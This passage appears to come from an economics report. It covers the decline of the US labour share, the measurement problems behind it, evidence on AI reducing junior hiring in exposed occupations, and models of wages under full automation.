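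Wages may still rise. *Functional Inequality*, a set of lecture slides by Ray (2024), describes the outcome as "a relative, not absolute crisis". All wages can grow without limit if retraining remains affordable and there are always occupations in which people are vastly more productive than robots. But if robots were at least a hundredth as productive as people in every occupation, wages would eventually reach a ceiling, though possibly a very high one.

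Ray objects that labour keeps its share in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model because they assume that machines cannot at first do newly created tasks. He and Mookherjee instead assume that inventors can make people, robots or other machines more productive at the same cost. They find that labour's share still goes to zero, because as capital grows, improving machines becomes at least as profitable as improving people. But their theory assumes that machines could already do every task at some price, and they acknowledge that labour could keep a positive share if some sectors could not be fully automated.

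The disagreement about new tasks is over how long only people will be able to do them. A new kind of software job supports the labour share much more if it employs people for thirty years than if an AI system learns it in six months. Ray and Mookherjee's theorem describes where labour's share ends up as capital grows without limit. Displacement along the way is gradual, so the theorem doesn't show how soon any of this would matter.

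## Why the labour share has fallen

The American labour share has fallen by about 11 percentage points since 2000. The task model predicts a fall when machines take over tasks faster than people find new ones, but economists have at least five other explanations. Part of the fall comes from the way statisticians divide income into pay and profit.

The usual American measure of the labour share covers businesses outside farming. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that it peaked at 66.2% in late 1960. It was still 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share fell by just over 2 points in the forty years before 2000 and by 11 in the twenty-six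 years after.

The US labour share probably fell again in the third quarter. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that unit labour costs, or pay per unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 2.0%. The labour share is unit labour costs divided by the price of output, so it falls whenever prices grow faster than these costs. If prices rose at an annual rate of 3%, the share dropped to about 52%.

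### What the figures count

Another common measure divides employee compensation by gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts this share at 49.6% in the third quarter. 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of gross domestic income.

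Employee compensation leaves out everything that self-employed people earn, while the Bureau counts an estimate of their pay, which makes its figure higher.

The Bureau also leaves out government, nonprofit organisations and owner-occupied housing. National accounts treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves. Almost none of this rent goes to wages, so including it lowers the labour share. Including government and nonprofits raises the share, because they pay wages but record almost no profit.

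The usual measures of the labour share count depreciation, the wear and ageing of buildings and equipment, as part of income. If an economy produces 100, pays 50 in wages and needs 15 to replace worn-out equipment, labour receives 50% of total income but 59% of what remains after depreciation. Software and servers need replacing sooner than buildings. As firms use more of these short-lived assets, depreciation grows and the measured labour share falls, even if owners have no more to spend.

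Tax law has also led some business owners to take their pay as profit. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by Jared Bernstein, describes work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on doctors, consultants and other professionals who own their firms. Many of these firms changed their legal form so that owners could take their earnings as profit and pay less tax. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000 to such changes. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, found that about a third of the fall in the Bureau's figure up to then came from the Bureau's assumption about self-employed people's pay. The two estimates concern different measures, so they cannot be added together.

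Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, objects that not all non-wage income goes to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, American wages and salaries grew by 68%, homeowners' rental income by 92%, and taxes on production and imports by 87%. After-tax corporate profits grew by 113%, but firms kept most of the increase, and dividend and interest payments grew by only 52%. Long is right that non-wage income should not all be treated as profit. But retained profits still belong to shareholders, and the Bureau's measure of the labour share has fallen steeply even though it excludes owner-occupied housing.

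### Kaldor's constant shares

For much of the twentieth century, economists tried to explain why the labour share did not change. Nicholas Kaldor argued in *A Model of Economic Growth* (1957) that wages and profits had kept roughly the same shares of income in Britain and the United States since the later nineteenth century. If so, average pay must have grown about as fast as output per worker, even as tractors, assembly lines and electric motors took over tasks from workers.

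The next year, Robert Solow doubted that the labour share of the whole economy was any steadier than it would be if the shares in separate industries moved independently. But Kaldor's claim held up well in the United States for decades. According to the New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), the share stayed near 63% through the late twentieth century. A sustained fall began only in the early 2000s, with a sharp drop during the financial crisis. By 2022, labour's share of American income was at its lowest since the Great Depression, according to an abstract by Loukas Karabarbounis reproduced in Jayakumar's *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026).

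Whether the labour share also fell in other rich countries depends on how it is measured. The OECD's *Employment Outlook* for 2012 reported that the median labour share in advanced economies fell from 66.1% in the early 1990s to 61.7% in the late 2000s. But in a 2020 paper, Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton removed housing and self-employment from the figures in a consistent way and found that the share had fallen in the United States but stayed fairly stable in most other large advanced economies. The twelve-country paper in the previous section found a slight average rise outside the United States between 1995 and 2021.

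Technology alone does not easily explain this difference. Computers and industrial robots cost much the same in Germany as in the United States, and German factories use more robots per worker.

### Software and housing

In 1999, American statisticians began to count firms' spending on software as investment, and in 2013 they did the same for research and development. Both changes lowered labour's measured share of output without changing anyone's pay. Suppose a firm sells 100 of goods and pays 60 in wages, including 10 to programmers who write software for the firm's own use. If the software counts as a running cost, output is 100 and labour's share is 60%. If it counts as an investment, output is 110 and labour's share is about 55%.

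*Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng, 2020) recalculated about ninety years of American data without counting spending on software and research as investment, and found that the whole decline disappeared. The fall in the labour share therefore coincides with the growth of software and research. The fall is still real, because software earns income for years and that income goes to its owner. The result matters for AI because the cost of developing a model is the kind of spending that statisticians now treat as investment.

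Matthew Rognlie made a similar argument about housing in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015). He studied the seven largest rich economies since 1948, subtracted depreciation, and separated housing from other capital. The long-run rise in capital's share of income came entirely from housing. Capital's share outside housing fell until the 1970s and then recovered. This is good evidence against the general claim that owners of machines steadily take more of what rich countries produce. It explains little of the fall in the Bureau's figure, because that figure leaves out owner-occupied homes and most of the fall came after 2000.

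### Cheaper machines and automation

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman proposed the best-known technological explanation in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014). They collected data for 59 countries between 1975 and 2012, and found that labour's share of corporate income had fallen by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 64%. Over the same period, the price of equipment and other investment goods fell by about a quarter relative to consumer goods, largely because of computers. The labour share tended to fall more in countries where the relative price of investment goods fell faster. From this pattern they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.25, and concluded that cheaper capital explained roughly half of the global decline.

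The conclusion depends on that elasticity, σ. In the standard model, capital's share changes in proportion to the cost of capital raised to the power 1 − σ. If σ is 1.25, a fall of a quarter in the cost raises capital's share from 36% to nearly 39%, about half of the 5 points. If σ is 0.8, the same fall lowers it to 34%, so labour's share rises. Most estimates of σ are below one, so cheaper machines would more likely have raised the labour share, unless they also let firms use machines for new tasks.

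Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure that possibility in *Automation and New Tasks*. They tracked labour's share in each American industry and removed the part of each change that changes in wages and capital costs could explain. They treated the remaining falls as displacement and the rises as reinstatement by new tasks. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced demand for labour by 0.48% a year and new tasks added 0.47%, a near balance that fits Kaldor's constant shares. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year while the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35%. A gap of 0.35% a year over thirty years reduces the labour share by about a tenth, or around 6 percentage points.

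The 6 points would be most of the fall before the pandemic. But the method also attributes to automation anything else that lowers an industry's labour share, including higher profit margins, weaker unions and the new treatment of software, so the figure is better read as an upper limit. Automation very probably accounts for some of the fall, because Acemoglu and Restrepo found larger displacement in industries that had adopted more robots or had begun with more routine work.

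### Superstar firms and weaker workers

The labour share can also fall without any firm changing how it works. Suppose one firm pays 70% of its income to workers and another pays 40%. If they are the same size, their combined labour share is 55%. If the second grows to twice the size of the first, the combined share drops to 50%.

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen argue that labour's share fell across the American economy as a few large firms took more of the sales. In census records from 1982 to 2012, the four largest firms' share of sales rose in all six sectors studied, and in the average retail industry it roughly doubled, to about 30%. Labour's share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated, and most of the fall came from the growth of firms that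 already paid out little of their income in wages. Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent found the same pattern in factories. Labour's share of manufacturing income fell from 62% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while in the typical factory it rose by about 3 points.

This evidence fits an account in which a few firms automate and then take over the market, but is hard to reconcile with one in which machines replace workers everywhere at once. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found that French firms which bought robots between 2010 and 2015 paid out a smaller share of their income in wages but hired more people, while their competitors shrank. Where this happens, automation and the growth of superstar firms are part of the same explanation, so economists cannot neatly divide the fall in the labour share between them.

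The New York Fed's economists found that practically all of the fall in the labour share in 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024 took place within industries, not through a shift in output towards industries with low labour shares. However, they used only fourteen broad sectors, so a shift from small shops to a giant retailer would count as a change within an industry.

Workers may also have lost the power to claim a part of their employers' profits. *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, 2020) estimates the extra pay that workers got from being in a union, a large firm or a high-paying industry, compared with similar workers elsewhere. This extra pay fell from about 12% of the net output of nonfinancial corporations in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s, which is enough to account for the whole fall in those corporations' labour share. The timing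 fits less well, because union membership in American private firms fell from about 17% of workers in 1983 to 9% in 2000, while the labour share held up.

Bernstein's evidence for weak bargaining power is more recent. Before 2000, low unemployment usually let workers raise their share, but lately the share has fallen while unemployment was low. Michael Feroli, a JPMorgan economist quoted by Phillips, finds that the rate of return on capital has been higher since the pandemic than before it. If firms had only added more of the same machines, the return on each one should have fallen. The higher return suggests instead that firms have gained market power, that workers have lost bargaining power, or that technology has let firms use capital for more tasks.

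### How much AI could explain

The Bureau's price and pay indexes imply that the labour share had fallen to about 54.6% by early 2024, before many firms relied on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code and images). More than four-fifths of the fall since 2000 had happened by then, so even if AI caused all of the later fall, it would account for only about a sixth of the total.

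The later fall is also very recent. The percentage change in labour's share is roughly the growth of hourly pay minus the combined growth of prices and productivity. The table shows this calculation for American business, using the Bureau's figures.

| | Hourly pay | Prices | Productivity | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +5.4% | +2.0% | +3.0% | +0.4% |
| 2025 | +4.5% | +2.4% | +2.2% | −0.2% |
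| Year to second quarter of 2026 | +3.5% | +4.7% | +2.1% | −3.3% |

The labour share hardly changed between early 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and the spring of 2025. Almost all of the fall came in the year to spring 2026, when the share dropped by 1.8 points. Productivity grew that year at about its average rate since 1947, and more slowly than in 2024, when the labour share rose slightly. The change was in prices, which rose faster than pay. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) links this inflation to oil.

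FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* series covers only employees, so it needs no assumption about self-employed people. Its timing is similar, with a rise of 1.0% over the year to the end of 2024 and a fall of 0.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2025.

The New York Fed's economists see little difference between the decline since the pandemic and those in earlier business cycles, but their industry analysis stops in 2024, before the steepest part. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a November speech that the past year's fall was particularly steep, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

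The economist Gregory Daco, whom Roytburg interviewed, argues that even the recent growth in productivity mostly predates AI. He attributes it to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and firms' caution about hiring after overhiring following the pandemic. The timing supports him, because Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, finds that productivity growth began to accelerate at the beginning of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's release and too early for it to have changed how most firms worked. But Daco does not measure AI's contribution, and Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI among the possible reasons output has lately grown so much faster than hours worked.

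AI could also lower the labour share without raising productivity much. It might slow hiring, leaving workers less able to demand raises that match inflation. It might also raise the profits of the few firms that sell chips and computing, and Daco thinks AI has so far only increased concentration. Data centres add to depreciation, which lowers the labour share as it is usually measured. No one has reliably estimated any of these effects yet.

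The figures for the third quarter of 2026 look more like an effect of AI. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, pay per unit of output fell, and employers added only 63,000 jobs a month. But quarterly figures are erratic. A month earlier the Bureau had estimated that growth at 3.6%, and over the whole year productivity grew 2.4%, less than in 2024.

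## Whether AI is replacing knowledge workers so far

The labour share combines every occupation, so it cannot show whether AI has taken work from programmers, clerks or translators. Payroll and tax records are more useful because they can be broken down by age, occupation and employer. Up to the middle of 2026, they show no general loss of jobs in the occupations where AI can do the most work. But young people are finding it harder to get into those occupations in the United States, France and Denmark, and economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

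### Exposure and comparison groups

An occupation is exposed if current AI can do or speed up many of its tasks. The best-known measure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who took each occupation's tasks from an American government database. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether such a model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. In the version most studies use, a task counts fully if a chatbot alone could do this, and half if somebody would first have to build extra software. An occupation with twenty tasks, of which eight count fully and six count half, scores 11 out of 20, or 55%. Software developers, bookkeepers and receptionists score high, and cleaners and building workers score low.

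The score measures what AI could do in principle, not whether any employer uses it. It also treats a task that AI takes over the same as one that AI helps a person finish sooner, although the two have different effects on demand for labour in the task model. The AI company Anthropic publishes an index that comes closer to separating them. The index counts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by task, and distinguishes those where the user hands the task over from those where the user works on it with the model. But it covers only Anthropic's customers.

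Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, so researchers compare changes in employment rather than levels. Suppose that after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment grew by 10% in less exposed occupations and fell by 5% in exposed ones. The 15-point difference measures AI's effect only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Some researchers compare exposed and less exposed staff within the same firm in the same month, so that events affecting the whole firm, such as a lost contract, don't distort the comparison.

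Other studies compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. This can miss an effect that both groups share. For example, if all employers stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to improve, comparing adopters with non-adopters will not reveal AI's effect on hiring.

### The 19% gap among young Americans

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million workers. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at the same set of firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, while employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%. Both figures are probably higher than those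 for the whole economy, because the sample leaves out firms that closed.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other group (89 is 19% less than 110). The table applies these figures to 100 young workers, 57 of whom had exposed jobs at the start.

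| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| Other occupations | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| All young workers | 100 | 98 | 110 |

Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in other occupations rather than losses in exposed ones. The shortfall is 12 jobs for every 100 young workers. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

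Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Workers aged 26 to 30 fall in between. In the main sample, their employment in the most exposed fifth fell about 7 points behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, but a longer sample shows a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they learn on the job. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. The economists also find that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where Claude's users tend to hand tasks over to it. In occupations where users mainly work alongside the model, employment held steady, and it rose slightly among workers over 40. This is their best evidence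 that AI is involved, because the effect of higher interest rates on an occupation probably would not depend on how people use a chatbot. The evidence is not conclusive, since the tasks people hand over completely may be routine ones that employers were already cutting.

Base salaries have grown at similar rates in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relation to exposure. If a growing number of applicants were pushing wages down, as in Marx's account of the reserve army, starting pay should fall first. However, the records exclude bonuses, overtime and shares, which are largest in the most exposed jobs.

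### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The same economists had reported a relative decline for young workers of 13% in August 2025 and 16% later that year. Those figures came from comparisons within firms, while the new 19% figure uses a simpler measure, so comparing them exaggerates the deterioration. On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The within-firm evidence has weakened since the economists improved how they match job titles to exposure scores. With the new data, the original method shows a decline of about 5% for the most exposed fifth, compared with 11% before, and this smaller decline could be due to chance. The decline for the second most exposed fifth is still about 12%. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the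 matching and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI has caused.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind those in the least exposed by about 13 points in the payroll records, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs did much better in the survey. The Census Bureau's recent revisions to the survey's population weights account for part of the difference. The evidence of a decline in private-sector offices is therefore fairly strong, but the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

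### Rival explanations for weak junior hiring

ChatGPT's effects are hard to measure because other changes that could also affect employment happened around the time it was released. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, technology firms were reversing their pandemic hiring, and a tax change had made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in one respect, such as sensitivity to interest rates, but differ in exposure to AI. The table shows how many percentage points employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls behind that in the least exposed fifth in these comparisons.

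| Compared with occupations similar in | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates explain very little of the gap. Construction is highly sensitive to them and has little exposure to AI, so if anything higher rates should have narrowed the gap. The measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may understate how much rate increases hurt office employers, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

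Pandemic hiring explains part of the fall since 2020, but not the part after 2022. Youth employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result, and leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

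That comparison also weakens the tax explanation. From 2022, American firms could no longer deduct the whole cost of research and software development in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive to employ. The rule should have mattered most in the technology jobs that the comparison leaves out. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the gap has widened since then.

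Offshoring is harder to rule out, because work that can be done from home can often be done from another country. Remote work may also make firms less willing to train beginners. However, the gap also appears in occupations that people mostly cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Using online career profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI and junior hiring largely disappears once they allow for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with payroll records, the link with AI survived but the link with remote work did not. Until somebody explains why the two sources disagree, remote work remains a serious alternative explanation.

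Accounting for education shrinks the gap most. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap falls by half or more, and the estimates become too imprecise to rule out zero at the 5% level. Employers may have turned away from young graduates for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But degrees certify the codified knowledge that AI reproduces best, so comparing only occupations with similar education may remove part of AI's own effect. A gap also remains among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which a turn away from graduates cannot explain. AI has probably contributed to the fall in junior hiring, though by less than the headline figure implies.

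### Danish firms that adopted AI

Danish records can show whether the firms that hire fewer young people are the ones using AI, which exposure scores cannot do. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from eleven exposed occupations, including accounting, customer support, journalism, software development and teaching.

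People whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but the gap was already that large before ChatGPT existed. After its release, users' pay and hours moved in line with everyone else's. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% up to December 2024. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

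This is strong evidence that firms' use of chatbots did not cause the early decline in Denmark. It does not rule out a general pause in hiring while firms waited to see what AI could do. Humlum and Vestergaard think any such effect was small, because the eleven occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of Danish hours and earnings. Their records also stop at the end of 2024, before employers had much experience with systems that carry out longer tasks.

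Economists at the Danish central bank have followed firms for another year and reach a different conclusion. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compares employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below trend than at non-adopters. The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which hired less rather than laying people off. Employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in others, while wages were unaffected.

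The extra year explains only part of the disagreement, because Bonin and colleagues already find a gap of 6% after two years. The study is good evidence that some small firms used AI instead of recruiting. Early adopters may have been due to slow down after growing unusually fast, but that would not easily explain why their exposed occupations fell so much further behind. The small firms employ too few people to affect the national total. Highly exposed Danish industries have lost jobs, but the economists attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI.

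Firm-level studies elsewhere also have mixed results. Meng and Chen's *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites American research in which firms that adopted AI slowed junior hiring, and other research in which firms that adopted Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. A tool that makes beginners more productive can slow or increase junior hiring, depending on how much more software customers want.

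### France and Canada

In France, the fall in hiring has not yet reduced employment at firms that use AI heavily. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study published in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. But fewer permanent contracts have ended too, and firms that report using AI intensively employ about as many people as would be expected from the record of other firms.

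The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. A second Journal du Net article, *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations and notes that jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work in the French figures, as it is in the American ones.

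Statistics Canada found little sign that AI was behind the fall in young people's hiring, as MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports. A general slump in hiring could still hide a smaller effect of AI.

### Freelancers, translators and customer support

It is easiest to see AI replacing workers where clients buy one task at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of an online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. These studies can date the change more precisely than payroll studies, because a client can switch to a chatbot the week it is released. But they cover platforms rather than whole professions,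 and a client who leaves a platform may still hire a writer elsewhere.

Most freelancers are not wage labourers, because they sell finished work rather than their time. An employer who has hired a translator for a year can ask her to check machine translations or deal with customers instead, but a client who needs one brochure translated has no other work for her. A fall in freelance work therefore shows that AI can replace a task, but it is a poor guide to how many employees will lose their jobs.

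Customer support is closer to ordinary employment. Payroll figures published by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, show that the number of young customer service representatives has fallen since late 2022, while employment of older ones has stayed fairly stable or grown. In experiments, chatbots helped less experienced workers most, but a firm whose existing staff can answer more questions needs fewer recruits unless customers also ask more.

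Programming tests the argument that weak demand is to blame. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has declined over the past two years in France and the United States while the industry's value added has risen. Rising output brought displaced workers back into jobs in the 1960s, but it has not done so in this industry. AI replacing programmers would produce this pattern, but so could offshoring.

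### Fewer hires rather than more layoffs

A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone. If 15 of its 100 employees leave in a year and it hires only 10 replacements, it loses 5% of its staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that this is how the employment gap opened between young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI and those in the least exposed. Hiring and departures have both slowed across the economy since 2022. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, but hiring slowed more in the most exposed.

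Direct reports of layoffs are consistent with this. In the summer of 2026, the pollster YouGov asked 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said yes, while 9% said AI had helped them win a promotion or other advancement. The 3% represents fewer than forty people, and workers often do not know why an employer let them go. The question also misses any effect on graduates who have not been hired, because they had no job to lose.

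AI has led to some layoffs, the first of them mainly in finance and information technology, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) from DG Trésor, the French Treasury. But DG Trésor warns that firms sometimes blame AI for job cuts they are making for other reasons, so company announcements are weak evidence.

Even when AI takes over a task, the employee who did it usually stays. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output. These are small examples of the new tasks that labour's share of income depends on in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. They have not yet raised pay, and it is too early to know how long they will need people.

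Total wage employment has not shrunk. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment across the American economy is still growing, and the Danish central bank finds national employment relatively unaffected. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use the monthly government survey of American households and find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who want a job but are not looking for one. These figures do not capture graduates who work in cafés because they could not get office jobs, since they still count as employed.

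Employers' expectations are mixed. In a survey of some 7,000 French firms reported by Genre and Parpais, firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years. In a euro-area survey described by Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that use AI more tend to expect faster growth in their workforce, but these may simply be the more successful firms.

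A fall in entry-level hiring takes many years to have much effect on total employment, so steady totals are less reassuring than they seem. Suppose careers last forty years and everyone joins an occupation at the bottom. New entrants then make up 2.5% of its workforce each year. If employers permanently hire a fifth fewer of them, the workforce shrinks by about 0.5% a year. That adds up to less than 2% since ChatGPT's release and about 10% after twenty years.

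## Wages if machines could do every task

So far, people who lost tasks to AI could move to tasks it could not do. Under full automation, machines could do every task in production, even if people still did some. Economists who model this case mostly agree that labour's share of income would shrink towards zero. They disagree about wages, which might collapse, level off or keep rising, depending largely on what else is scarce.

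### How wages can rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study a possible path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people can do. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they measure by how much computation a machine needs. This ranking does not match what people find hard. For example, a machine can add two numbers in one operation but needs a great many to walk over uneven ground.

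Machines can do the tasks in this ranking up to an automation frontier, which moves up as computing improves. Only people can do the tasks above it. New occupations do not add tasks to the ranking, because Korinek and Suh treat them as new combinations of old abilities. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, combines reading, judging and deciding what to try next. Their model therefore leaves out the new tasks that support labour's share of income in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

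In tasks that machines can do, one unit of capital does as much as one worker. A worker earns more than a unit of capital as long as there are fewer workers for each task that only people can do than units of capital for each task that machines can do. As machines become able to do more tasks, capital is spread over more tasks and workers are left with fewer. Labour stops being scarce when machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks, where K is capital and L is labour. With ten units of capital per worker, that is 10/11, or about 91%. Beyond this threshold, some workers return to tasks that machines also do, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

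The table shows one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital and one worker. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2, so doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. A wage of 1 equals what the worker would produce without machines.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
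| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage rises almost sevenfold and then falls by 85%, even though 9% of the tasks still require people. Those tasks no longer keep the wage high because the whole workforce is available to do them. If the economy works like this, a long record of automation raising wages is poor evidence that the next advance will raise them too.

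### Whether tasks have a maximum complexity

More capital postpones the collapse in wages. With 99 units of capital per worker, labour stays scarce until machines can do 99% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on how fast saving adds capital compared with how fast automation spreads. Saving can prevent the collapse only if there are always some tasks that machines can't do.

If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, perhaps because the brain's computing power is finite, machines will eventually be able to do every task. The wage then falls to what a unit of capital earns, however much people have saved. If complexity has no limit, wages depend on how fast automation advances. With the values Korinek and Suh use, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run, and wages collapse if the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks faster than that. If it shrinks more slowly, wages keep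 growing, and they grow fastest when it shrinks by 9% a year. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, it shrinks by 1% a year and wages grow by about 2%.

Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation within twenty years and within five. In both cases, wages collapse before the last task is automated, after about three years in the faster case. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves many harder tasks that machines still can't do. Wages collapse at first but start to rise around the ninth year, once firms have built enough machines to make labour scarce again. These dates illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The twenty-year and five-year timelines come from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in 2023.

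The level to which wages fall is the weakest part of Korinek and Suh's analysis. Philip Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) argues that when Korinek and Suh made machines perfect substitutes for people, they had no particular reason to hold one parameter of their production function fixed rather than another. A different choice would have given a different final wage, possibly a high one. Their model shows that wages can peak before full automation, but not how well people would be paid afterwards.

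### Bottleneck work and the price of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) focuses on what happens after full automation. He assumes that AI can do any work with enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, "compute" includes both the computing and the energy needed to run machines.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the amount or value of that work does too. His examples include producing energy, growing food, delivering goods and doing science. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the work's amount and value stay bounded. Crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary, and Restrepo suspects academic economics is too.

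AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. The number of people is fixed, so if one kind of bottleneck work were left to people alone, its price would keep rising until it became profitable for firms to use compute for it. People may continue to do all the supplementary work, because its price need not rise that far.

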